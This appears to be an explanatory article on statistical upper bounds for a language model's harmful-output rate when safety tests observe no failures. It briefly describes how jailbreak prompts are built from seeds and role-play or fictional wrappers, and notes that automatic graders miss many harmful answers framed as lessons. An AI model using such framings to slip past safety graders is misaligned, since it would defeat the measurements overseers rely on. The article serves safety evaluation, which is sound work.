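# Bounding a model's failure rate when no harmful output was observed

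## What can a test with no failures tell us about a failure rate?

Developers and outside testers check the safety of a large language model by sending it prompts and counting the harmful answers. A count of zero limits how often the model can plausibly give a harmful answer, but it does not show that the model never does. By a standard statistical rule, if n prompts produced no harmful output, the true rate is no higher than about 3/n at 95% confidence.

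The rule holds for prompts whose outcomes are independent. Safety testers rarely have such prompts, because they tend to produce them in batches by applying one trick to many requests, and the prompts in a batch are likely to succeed or fail together. This dependence causes much of the difficulty in interpreting a test with no failures.

### Prompts, graders and jailbreaks

An evaluation prompt is a text that a tester sends to the model to see how it responds. In a safety test, it usually asks for something the model should refuse. A grader then labels the answer as harmful or not. The grader can be a person, but testers mostly use software when there are thousands of answers. This software can range from a simple search for refusal phrases to a second language model with written scoring instructions. A failure is an output that the grader labels as harmful, and a clean result means that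 the tester observed no failures in a test of n prompts.

A jailbreak is a prompt crafted to get past a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how one industry consortium builds jailbreaks for testing. The consortium starts with plain harmful requests, called seeds, and turns each into one or more attack prompts, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play scene. It classifies the hazard (the kind of harm, such as violent crime) separately from the attack (the method used to get past the safeguards), because testers can use the same attack for every hazard. The test used 264 seeds, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and twelve attacks, against eight models with publicly available weights. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain seeds to 18.65% across the eleven attacks that could be analysed.

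A few hundred seeds and a dozen techniques produce many prompts that resemble each other. A family is a group of prompts that share a jailbreak technique or a template (a fixed text with a slot for the request). There is some reason to expect prompts in the same family to have similar outcomes. Maple and colleagues point out that some developers may train a system to reject prompts that look like jailbreaks, even when the request is harmless. A model trained this way will refuse nearly every request in a template it recognises, but may well comply with many requests in a template it does not recognise.

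### Why zero failures is not a zero rate

A tester sees failures only on the prompts they sent, but the failure rate covers all the prompts they might have sent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare this to a clinical trial, where doctors use survival among the enrolled patients to estimate survival in a wider population. Red-teamers (people who attack a model to test it) similarly use the observed share of successful attacks to estimate a quantity that nobody observes directly. When no attack succeeds, the obvious estimate is zero, but models with quite different failure rates could all have produced that result.

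A model that sometimes fails can still pass a test with no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often this would happen with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 100 would show no failures only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. The chance of a clean result rises to 59.4% for a model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000, and to 94.9% for one that fails on 1 in 10,000. At that last rate, a tester would almost always see the same result as with a model that never fails.

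Rates that low can still matter, because users send a model far more prompts than testers do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed use at billions of queries a day. Most of those are ordinary questions, so a failure rate measured on harmful requests does not apply to them. But even if only a million a day resembled the test prompts, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about a hundred failures a day.

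A model that sometimes complies with harmful requests can still show no failures in a test, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak applied, to Llama 2-7B, a small, old model. With one answer per request, none of their three automatic graders found a failure. They then collected 100 answers to each request at the same randomness setting. For half of the requests, a grader built on the language model Qwen3 judged at least one answer harmful. One of the researchers also read answers by hand and put the share at about 42%, which they describe as an informal estimate. The exact share is uncertain because some answers were incoherent and nobody had validated the Qwen3 grader for this use.

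### What the failure rate is a rate of

In that experiment the model and the requests stayed the same, and the result moved from none to half because the researchers asked more often and counted a request as failed if any of its answers was harmful. The failure rate is therefore not a property of the model alone. Chouldechova and colleagues supply notation that makes the ingredients visible. Write P for a prompt drawn at random from a distribution D, L for the model, φ for its settings (such as the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are), and J for the grader, which returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With one answer per prompt, the failure rate is

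p = Pr[ J(L(P; φ); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D.

p is the chance that a prompt drawn from a stated distribution produces a failure, given this model, these settings and this grader. Kaur likewise points out that changing the elicitation procedure or the scoring rule changes the measured harm rate, even when the model stays the same.

Changing only the grader can greatly change the measured failure rate. Nguyen and colleagues tried an attack called DeepInception, which hides a request inside a fictional story, on 50 requests and three models. A fine-tuned classifier found no failures in the 150 cases, while the Qwen3 grader found 56, or 37%. A tester who had only the classifier could have used the 3/n rule to report a failure rate of at most 2%. It isn't clear which grader is closer to the truth, because the study had no independent human labels to check them against. The 2% bounds the rate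 of outputs that the classifier flags, which may differ from the rate of harmful outputs that the reader of a safety report presumably cares about.

The distribution D also needs care, because testers seldom draw prompts at random from a well-defined pool. They assemble them from published papers, practitioners' reports and their own attempts. Anyone who reports a rate from such a collection has to say what larger pool it represents. A test that bounds the failure rate for role-play attacks on 24 particular requests does not by itself bound the rate for whatever hostile users will send next year.

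### Independent prompts and the count of failures

Two prompts are independent if, once the failure rate is known, the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of the other, as with coin tosses. When a test consists of a large number n of independent prompts, each with the same small chance p of failure, the number of failures very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. It depends only on the expected number of failures, n times p.

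If a model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 independent prompts will produce one failure on average, but the count will vary if the test is repeated with fresh prompts. About 37% of tests would show no failures, 37% one, 18% two, and 8% three or more. The chance of no failures is practically the same for 10,000 prompts at a rate of 1 in 10,000, because the expected count is again one.

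Now suppose that the 1,000 prompts are trivial rewordings of a single prompt, so that either all of them fail or none does, and that the chance of them all failing is 1 in 1,000. The failure rate for any one prompt hasn't changed. But 99.9% of tests would now have no failures, instead of 37%, so the tester would learn very little from seeing none.

### What a 95% upper bound guarantees

An upper bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with a test's result, as computed by a fixed procedure. The "95%" describes the procedure. If a tester repeated the entire test many times and computed a bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds should be at or above the true failure rate, whatever that rate is. For a related problem, *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires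 that the probability of the bound covering the unknown quantity be at least the stated level for every possible value of the underlying rates. The bound is one-sided because the procedure guards only against reporting a number that is too low.

If a model's failure rate were high, a test with no failures would be very unlikely. The tester finds the failure rate at which a test would have no failures 5% of the time, and reports that rate as the upper bound. With 3,000 independent prompts, the bound is about 1 in 1,000.

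After a test with no failures, the probability that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 depends on which failure rates were plausible before the test. The 95% guarantee doesn't give this probability, because the method for calculating the bound doesn't use that information. If the true rate is 1 in 500, only about one test in 400 would have no failures, and the reported bound would be wrong in every one of those tests. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, about 74% of tests would have no failures, and the bound would be right in all of them.

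### The same problem in medicine

Doctors faced this problem long before AI testers did. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, the medical literature first discussed the 3/n rule in 1975, and the rule's origin is unknown. Later writers cite *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) repeat its examples, which include a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatal accident.

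Their most detailed example concerns a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The established agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients with no reactions. This doesn't show that the new agent is as safe as the old one, let alone safer, because the upper bound on its risk is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. Lowering the bound to the old agent's risk would take about 2,000 patients in a row with no reaction.

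Surgeons began using the rule in the 1990s, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some of them were reporting no deaths or no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported the accident surgeons feared most, a major blood vessel injury that leads to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk per operation ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They argued that, with figures like these, it was "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend a technique based on a single study. In *How to do it*, a thyroid surgeon describes using the rule to tell patients, before they consent, about the risk of complications that have not yet occurred in the surgeon's own operations.

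*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for adverse effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. In an AI test, the number of patients corresponds to n, and the thoroughness of the search corresponds to the quality of the grader.

The comparison is weaker on independence. Eypasch and colleagues treat patients or operations as independent observations, which seems a fair approximation, even if one surgeon's habits affect all of that surgeon's patients. Prompts in a safety test have much more in common. Kaur notes that benchmark builders generate them from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, so the number of prompts overstates how much information the test provides. Maple and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own benchmark, listing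 the repeated transformation of a relatively small set of seeds among their reasons for not yet publishing each model's results by hazard.

### Three thousand prompts in thirty families

In a hypothetical test, a tester puts 100 different harmful requests into each of 30 jailbreak templates, producing 30 families of prompts and 3,000 prompts in all. The model answers each prompt once under fixed settings. The same grader labels every answer and flags none as harmful.

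If the 3,000 outcomes are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At the other extreme, each template defeats the model on either all 100 requests or none. The tester has then made only 30 observations, one per template, and the same data give a bound close to 1 in 10. Real families presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, so the tester needs to know how many independent observations the 3,000 outcomes amount to.

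## How does the Poisson generating function produce the bound?

The bound of about 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 independent prompts depends only on the chance of zero failures, which can be calculated in one line of algebra. Using a probability generating function takes slightly longer and gives the same answer, but the method also works when the grader misses some harmful outputs or when failures cluster.

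### The chance of a zero count

Let K be the number of failures in a test of n prompts. The probability generating function of K is

G(s) = E[s^K] = P(K = 0) + P(K = 1)·s + P(K = 2)·s² + P(K = 3)·s³ + …

Here E means the average over all the results the test could have had, and s is a number between 0 and 1 with no meaning of its own yet. The lecture notes *Discrete random variables* present the function as a concise summary of a distribution, since each probability multiplies its own power of s. Setting s to 0 removes every term except the first, so

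G(0) = P(K = 0).

The chance of a clean result is therefore the value of the generating function at zero.

A single prompt gives one failure with chance p and none with chance 1 − p, so its generating function is 1 − p + ps. For n prompts, s^K is a product of n factors, one per prompt. If the prompts are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and

G(s) = (1 − p + ps)^n.

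This is the generating function of the binomial distribution. The Society of Actuaries' *An Inventory of Discrete Distributions* gives it as [1 + q(z − 1)]^m for counts of insurance losses. At s = 0 the function equals (1 − p)^n, the chance that all n prompts pass.

To reach the Poisson form, let n grow while p shrinks, so that the expected number of failures, λ = np, stays the same. Since p = λ/n, the binomial function becomes

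G(s) = (1 + λ(s − 1)/n)^n.

As n grows, (1 + x/n)^n approaches e^x for any fixed x. Here x is λ(s − 1), so the limit is

G(s) = exp(λ(s − 1)) = exp(np(s − 1)).

Written out as a series, this is e^(−λ) times (1 + λs + λ²s²/2 + …), and the coefficients are the Poisson probabilities. With λ = 1 they give the 37%, 37% and 18% for tests with no failures, one and two. At s = 0 the whole expression reduces to

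P(K = 0) = exp(−np).

The Poisson limit already closely approximates the binomial for tests of ordinary size. With 520 prompts and a failure rate of 1 in 100, the chance of observing no failures is 0.54% under the binomial formula and 0.55% under the Poisson formula.

### Solving for the failure rate

The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result has a 5% chance. Setting exp(−np) = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

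upper bound = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

The binomial formula doesn't need the Poisson limit. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

exact upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The exact formula is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives a bound for any number of failures. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the method to bound how often a detector of AI-written text wrongly flags human writing. The 95% guarantee there covers repeated audits of the same fixed size, including those that find errors. A tester who wants that guarantee must therefore report the bound for one failure if one occurs. That bound uses the first two terms of the series. Solving e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 4.74, so the bound is 4.74/n. With 3,000 prompts, a single failure would raise the bound from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

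The Poisson bound is always slightly higher than the exact one. For any p above zero, 1 − p is smaller than e^(−p), so the Poisson formula overstates the chance of observing no harmful outputs, and p must be slightly larger before that chance falls to 5%. The error is conservative and shrinks quickly as n grows.

| Prompts, no failures | Exact bound | Poisson bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
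| 30 | 9.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.576% | 0.577% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.0999% | 0.1000% |

The gap is about 1.5/n of the bound, or 0.3% for 520 prompts. Medical writers usually recommend the rule of three only for n above 30. *The First Positive* (2022) explains that above that size, the rule agrees with the exact limit to the nearest percentage point. A safety test that aims at rates far below 1% needs closer agreement, but its n is in the hundreds or thousands, where the two formulas differ by much less than a percentage point.

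For test sets the size of existing ones, Kaur reports exact bounds on the failure rate of 0.57% (1 in 174) after 520 prompts with no harmful output, and 0.14% (1 in 701) after 2,100.

Even a small upper bound can leave a practical question unanswered. *The First Positive* considers a test with no false positives in 13,000 cases, which puts the upper bound on its false-positive rate at about 1 in 4,300. The condition is so rare that only 1.7% of positive results would be correct if the false-positive rate were at this bound, whereas all of them would be correct if the rate were zero.

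### Other confidence levels and other constants

The bound is −ln(α)/n, where α is the probability of observing no harmful output if the failure rate equals the bound. A stricter confidence level changes only the numerator.

| Confidence level | α | Bound | With 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, one-sided | 0.10 | 2.30/n | 0.44% |
| 95%, one-sided | 0.05 | 3.00/n | 0.58% |
| 95%, two-sided | 0.025 | 3.69/n | 0.71% |
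| 99%, one-sided | 0.01 | 4.61/n | 0.89% |
| 99%, two-sided | 0.005 | 5.30/n | 1.02% |

Particle physicists use the 90% constant when they search for a rare process and record no events. *Advanced Statistics 2* (2013), a lecture for physicists, derives it the same way. A Poisson count with mean 2.3 is zero 10% of the time, so 2.3 is the 90% limit on the expected number of events.

The two-sided constants come from intervals with both a lower and an upper limit, which split the 5% chance of error equally between a lower limit that is too high and an upper limit that is too low. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use such an interval to bound how often a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. When no answer is harmful, the lower limit is zero and cannot be too high, but they still set the upper limit at 1 − (α/2)^(1/n),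 where α is now the total chance of error. Two testers with the same clean result could therefore report upper limits of 3/n and 3.7/n, both at 95% confidence.

A third constant comes from the Wilson interval, which approximates the binomial distribution with a normal curve. *Bounded Loops* (2026) gives its two-sided 95% upper limit after zero failures as 3.84/(n + 3.84), slightly higher than the exact two-sided limit when n is large. The one-sided Wilson limit would be about 2.7/n, which is too low because the chance of seeing no failures at that rate is still nearly 7%, not 5%.

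*Bounded Loops* also shows how easy it is to use the wrong n. It tested whether a checking procedure would accept defective programs by giving it 271 altered ones. The procedure accepted none, and an earlier version of the paper put the upper limit at 1.4%, based on all 271. But 62 of the altered programs still worked correctly, so accepting them would have been correct. An outside reviewer noticed this, and using only the remaining 209 raised the limit to 1.8%. Similarly, if a safety test mixes harmless and harmful requests, a bound on the failure rate for harmful requests should count only those in n.

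### When the grader misses harmful outputs

The bounds above apply to outputs that the grader flags. To bound the rate of all harmful outputs, a tester has to allow for those the grader misses. Let H be the number of harmful outputs in the test, flagged or not, and let h be the chance that a prompt produces one. Suppose the grader flags each harmful output independently with detection probability d and never flags a harmless one.

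If the test produced k harmful outputs, the grader misses all of them with probability (1 − d)^k. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

P(no flags) = E[(1 − d)^H] = G(1 − d),

where G is now the generating function of H. This gives s a concrete meaning: it is the chance that the grader misses a harmful output. A perfect grader has s = 0, and the formula reduces to G(0). A grader that flags nothing has s = 1, and since G(1) = 1, its tests are always clean.

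Van Dantzig introduced this interpretation of generating functions in the 1940s and called it "collective marks". Runnenburg's *On the use of the method of collective marks in queuing theory* applies it to customers in a queue. If each customer is independently marked with probability 1 − X, the generating function of the number of customers, evaluated at X, is the probability that no customer is marked. In a safety test, the harmful outputs correspond to the customers and the grader's flags to the marks.

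The formula doesn't require H to be a Poisson count. *Generating functions* (2026), a course sheet from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics (BME), notes that every probability generating function increases between 0 and 1. Given the same pattern of harmful outputs, a less sensitive grader can therefore only make a clean result more likely, even if those outputs cluster.

For a Poisson count, G(1 − d) = exp(nh(1 − d − 1)) = exp(−nhd), and setting this to 0.05 gives

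upper bound on h = 3/(nd).

A grader that catches three quarters of harmful outputs gives a bound of 4/n instead of 3/n, the same bound a perfect grader would give with 0.75n prompts.

The binomial version puts the chance of no flags at (1 − hd)^n. Vets use the same expression to check herds for disease. AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance* gives the chance of detecting an infected group as 1 − (1 − hd)^n, where h is the share of infected animals and d is the test's sensitivity. APHIS, the US Department of Agriculture's animal health service, gives an example in *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*. Inspectors who want a 95% chance of detecting a disease that affects 10% of a large herd need to sample 33 animals if their test catches 86% of infections. With a perfect test, they would need about 28. The formula 3/(nd) gives 10.6% for 33 animals, close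 to the 10% in the example.

A test with no flags can still contain harmful outputs if the grader is imperfect. In *Marking and re-marking* (2025), Aldridge proves that if each item in a random count is independently kept or discarded, the numbers kept and discarded are independent of each other only when the count is Poisson. Suppose a model gives a harmful output to 1 prompt in 1,000, and a grader that flags each harmful output with probability d = 0.75 checks 3,000 answers. On average, it misses 0.75 harmful outputs per test. Because the count is very nearly Poisson, the average is also 0.75 among tests with no flags, and about half of those tests contain at least one harmful output.

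Measured values of d vary widely. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two annotators labelled 200 model responses and judged 112 of them unsafe. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model used as the grader, misclassified 13 of those 112 as safe, so d was about 0.88 and the bound would be 3.4/n. The grader in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) missed 76 of 146 harmful cases, so d was about 0.48 and the bound would be 6.2/n, more than twice the usual figure.

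These values of d are estimates from small samples. A tester can allow for this by splitting the 5% chance of error into 2.5% for the estimate of d and 2.5% for the clean result. With 99 unsafe responses caught out of 112, the lower limit on d is about 0.81. The constant for 2.5% is 3.69, so the bound becomes 3.69/(0.81n), or about 4.6/n.

A grader that does badly on one kind of output is harder to allow for. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, 63 of the 76 missed cases had an educational or explanatory framing. If a jailbreak template leads the model to write its answers as lessons, such a grader may miss nearly all the harmful ones. An average d measured on other outputs would then be too high for that template, and the bound would be too low.

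Real graders also flag some harmless outputs. If f is the chance of flagging a harmless output, the overall chance of a flag is hd + (1 − h)f, a standard relation that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses to correct a grader's results. False alarms only add to the chance of a flag, so a clean result is less likely than the formula without them gives, and an upper bound on h that ignores them is still valid.

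The usual correction for grader errors works poorly when there are no flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both estimate h by solving this relation with error rates measured on human-labelled examples. For a grader with d = 0.75 and f = 0.01, having no flags gives an estimate of −1.4%, which is impossible for a rate.

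Such a grader would almost never produce a clean result in a large test anyway. Nguyen and colleagues give the chance of at least one false alarm in K independent answers as 1 − (1 − f)^K. Even with a false-alarm rate f of 1 in 1,000, a test with 3,000 harmless answers would have at least one false alarm 95% of the time. A tester may have people check the flagged answers and discard the false alarms. The detection probability then has to cover both steps, because a reviewer can also dismiss a harmful output.

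### How many prompts a given bound needs

Solving the exact formula for the sample size gives the number of prompts that must all pass before the bound falls below a chosen rate. The last column bounds the rate of harmful outputs when the grader catches 75% of them.

| Rate to bound | 95% | 99% | 95%, d = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 398 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3,993 |
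| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 39,942 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 399,430 |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many prompts, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. Of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur reviewed, seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100, so finding no harmful output on any one of them cannot bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000.

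Once the number of possible prompts is large, it has almost no effect on how many a tester needs to sample. APHIS makes the same point about herds. Sampling 33 animals is enough whether the herd has 1,000 animals or 100,000, as long as the aim is to detect the same percentage. The sample must be random, though, which is much harder to arrange for prompts than for cattle.

### What the bound allows after deployment

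The same formula gives the chance that a model at the upper bound gets through N further uses without a failure. At the exact bound, a single use passes with probability 0.05^(1/n), so N independent uses all pass with probability

0.05^(N/n).

This comes to 74% when N is a tenth of n, 22% when N is half of n, and 5% when N equals n. The chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 0.23n uses. After a clean test of 3,000 prompts, that is roughly 700 uses.

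These percentages are the worst case the bound allows, and a model with a lower failure rate would do better, perhaps much better. They are not a forecast, which would require Bayesian methods.

A developer can also ask how many uses will pass before the first failure. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives a method for predicting how many answers to a given prompt should all be safe with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a model whose failure rate equals the upper bound, the first failure comes after about n/3 uses on average, but the number of uses that will all be safe with 90% probability is only about 0.035n. With n = 3,000, these figures are 1,000 and 105 uses.

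Repeated attempts by one user also count as further uses. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts, and a 98% chance in 400. A test of 299 prompts with no harmful output only just brings the bound below 1%.

Suppose a deployed model receives a million prompts a day that resemble those in the test. The developer would need to test ten million prompts without observing a failure for the chance of a failure-free day to be at least 74%, even at the upper bound on the failure rate.

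### The assumptions

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, states the rule's requirements most simply: independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Testers can break these conditions without noticing.

Kaur gives the example of an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the previous answer. This counts as one trial, not a hundred, and a second trial would need a new start with a different expert or a fresh random seed. The bound also depends on the model's settings. For one prompt, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0, so a bound from the first setting would not have applied to the second.

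The number of prompts must also not depend on the results. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts, starts again with 1,000 new ones if any fail, and reports the first run without a failure, trying at most three times. A model with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing any one run, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of the three. The reported bound would be too low almost three times as often as the tester intended.

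The bound of 3/n on the failure rate assumes that:

- the tester draws the prompts at random from the stated distribution;
- the outcomes of the prompts are independent;
- every draw has the same chance p of producing a failure;
- each prompt gets one answer, which the grader labels as a failure or not;
- the model, its settings and the grader stay the same throughout the test;
- n includes only prompts that belong to the distribution in question;
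- the tester fixes n in advance and reports the result whatever it is.

The bound of 3/(nd) on the rate of harmful outputs also assumes that:

- d is known, or the tester uses a lower limit for it;
- d describes the kinds of harmful output that this model produces on these prompts;
- the grader misses each harmful output independently of the others.

The deployment calculation also assumes that:

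- later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and are independent of one another;
- the model and its settings don't change after the test.

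## How far should a clean result change our beliefs?

Even when all these assumptions hold, the probability that the failure rate is below the 95% bound can be well under 95%, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

Suppose a company tests 100,000 models with 3,000 independent prompts each. 99,000 of the models fail on 1 prompt in 500, and the other 1,000 fail on 1 in 10,000. About 244 of the worse models and 741 of the better ones will have a clean result. About a quarter of the models with a clean result therefore have a failure rate of 1 in 500, twice the reported bound of 1 in 1,000. The 95% guarantee still holds because it covers all the tests, and nearly all the worse models produced failures and received higher bounds. If the company had started with equal numbers of each kind, the bound would have been right for 99.7% of the clean results.

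### Bounds from a prior distribution

Bayes' theorem extends this calculation to any starting beliefs. The tester describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test with a prior distribution, then multiplies it by the chance of a clean result at each rate:

posterior(p) ∝ prior(p) × (1 − p)^n.

Rescaling the result so that its total is 1 gives the posterior distribution, which describes the tester's beliefs after the test. A 95% Bayesian bound is the failure rate with 95% of the posterior probability below it.

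A uniform prior treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives the resulting 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is the exact frequentist bound for n + 1 clean prompts. After 520 clean prompts, both methods give 0.57%. Reading "95% confidence" as "95% probability" therefore gives almost the right answer for someone who holds a uniform prior. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, similarly notes for radiation counts that treating exp(−θ), the chance of a zero count, as a probability distribution for the expected count θ is the same as using a uniform prior.

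The Jeffreys prior comes from a rule that gives consistent answers whether the tester works with the rate or a transformation of it, such as its square root. For a Poisson count it is proportional to 1/√p, so it favours low rates. *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) gives the limits for a count of x as quantiles of the chi-square distribution, with 2x + 2 degrees of freedom for the uniform prior and 2x + 1 for the Jeffreys prior. At x = 0, the bounds are 3.00/n and 1.92/n respectively. The Jeffreys bound doesn't have the frequentist guarantee, because a model with a failure rate of 1.92/n has a 15% chance of a clean result.

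Semkow prefers an exponential prior with a mean of one event per test. This prior has the same effect as a second clean test of equal size, so it halves the bound to 1.5/n. But it already gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n before the tester sends any prompts.

| Prior | Chance, before the test, of a rate below 1 in 1,000 | 95% bound after 3,000 clean prompts | Chance that the next 3,000 all pass |
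|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 2% | 1 in 1,560 | 71% |
| Semkow's | 95% | 1 in 2,000 | 67% |

The last column is a forecast averaged over the posterior, whereas the earlier figure of 5% for another n prompts applied only to a model exactly at the upper bound. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, use such forecasts to correct the common mistake of expecting at most three failures in a second test of the same size. Three is a limit on the average number of failures, and the actual number can be higher. Under the uniform prior, the second test has no failures with probability 1/2, one with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/8, and so on. The chance of three or fewer is 93.75%, just short of 95%, so they suggest a "Rule of Four".

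### The debate over priors for zero counts

The choice among these priors would hardly matter if the data contained many failures. Winkler and colleagues show how much it matters when there are none, using the contrast agent given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. They tried symmetric priors that statisticians consider uninformative, from the uniform to ones concentrated near 0 and 1, and the 95% bound ranged from 1.8% to almost zero. Before any data, each of these priors gave a 50% chance that the agent harms more than half of patients, which no radiologist would have believed.

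They recommend a prior based on what doctors know. In their example, the expected risk is 0.15%, the same as for the old agent, and there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. With the data from the 167 patients, that 95% bound falls to 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. The low bound comes mostly from the prior. The distribution they fitted to the two judgements already gives about an 88% chance that the risk is below 0.11%, and the patient data raise this only to 95%. A doctor who accepted both judgements but chose a differently shaped distribution could get quite a different bound.

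Tuyl and colleagues defend the uniform prior. They find that, of the common uninformative priors, only the uniform and Zellner's agree with the rule of three. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (2017), Tuyl argues that a newer "overall objective" prior is inadequate when some counts are zero, and again prefers the uniform. Agreement with the frequentist bound is convenient, but it doesn't make the uniform prior a good description of what testers believe. The uniform prior gives a model only a 0.1% chance of failing on fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, and few testers would put the chance that low for a model trained to refuse them.

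Winkler and colleagues warn that using a pessimistic prior, or simply the upper bound, to avoid harm can backfire when the number feeds into another calculation. For the medical test with no false positives in 13,000 cases, using the upper bound as the false-positive rate gives a positive result less than a 2% chance of being correct. A prior informed by medical experts raises this to 5.3%. A safety tester could make a similar mistake by using an old model's upper bound as the baseline for a new model, since too high a baseline makes the new model look like an improvement.

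Gelman (2005) also thinks a zero count can't give a good interval without prior information, but would rather get that information from data on near misses than from a prior on the rate.

### If the failure rate might be exactly zero

A uniform prior on the failure rate gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero, so no number of clean prompts can persuade someone who holds it that a model never fails. Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, apply this to certifying a system by testing alone. If a tester draws n prompts at random from N possible prompts and all n pass, the chance that all N would pass is (n + 1)/(N + 1). For 3,000 prompts out of a million, that chance is 0.3%, and for a fixed n it approaches zero as N grows.

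Many scientists find this too pessimistic. Jeffreys proposed setting aside some prior probability for the two extremes, in which every trial succeeds or every trial fails. Bernardo later put a single lump of probability k on the case in which every trial succeeds. With the rest spread uniformly, the probability that the model never fails becomes

k(n + 1) / [k(n + 1) + 1 − k].

For k = 1/2, this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99.97% after 3,000 clean prompts. Even a sceptic who starts at k = 1% reaches 97% after the same number of prompts.

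That seems far too much to learn from 3,000 prompts. It happens because the uniform part of the prior puts nearly all its weight on rates that the test would easily have detected, so a clean result leaves little probability on any rate but zero. If the sceptic instead thinks a model that can fail does so on 1 prompt in 10,000, the same result raises the probability of a zero rate from 1% to only 1.3%.

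For conventional software, we can reasonably assign some probability to a failure rate of zero, because a program with no faults never fails. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a theory in which assessors first use the standards the developers followed to judge how likely the program is to be fault-free. If that probability is z, the program's chance of running without failure is at least z, however many times it is used. A large z is harder to justify for a language model, because a model that samples its words has some chance of producing almost any text. Its failure rate is therefore probably never exactly zero, though it may be too low to matter.

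### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants, developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid choosing a full prior. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the assessor uses the one that gives the most pessimistic estimate.

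Suppose a tester is 50% sure that a model's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, has no other beliefs about the rate, and then sees no failures in a test of 3,000 prompts. The tester should now be at least about 94% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This minimum comes from the worst-case prior, which puts half its probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other half just above 1 in 1,000. The chance of a clean result is 74% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one, so the probability of the lower rate after a clean result is 0.74/(0.74 + 0.05), or about 94%. For a tester who was only 10% sure at the start, the minimum would be 62%, and a tester with no prior beliefs would have no guarantee.

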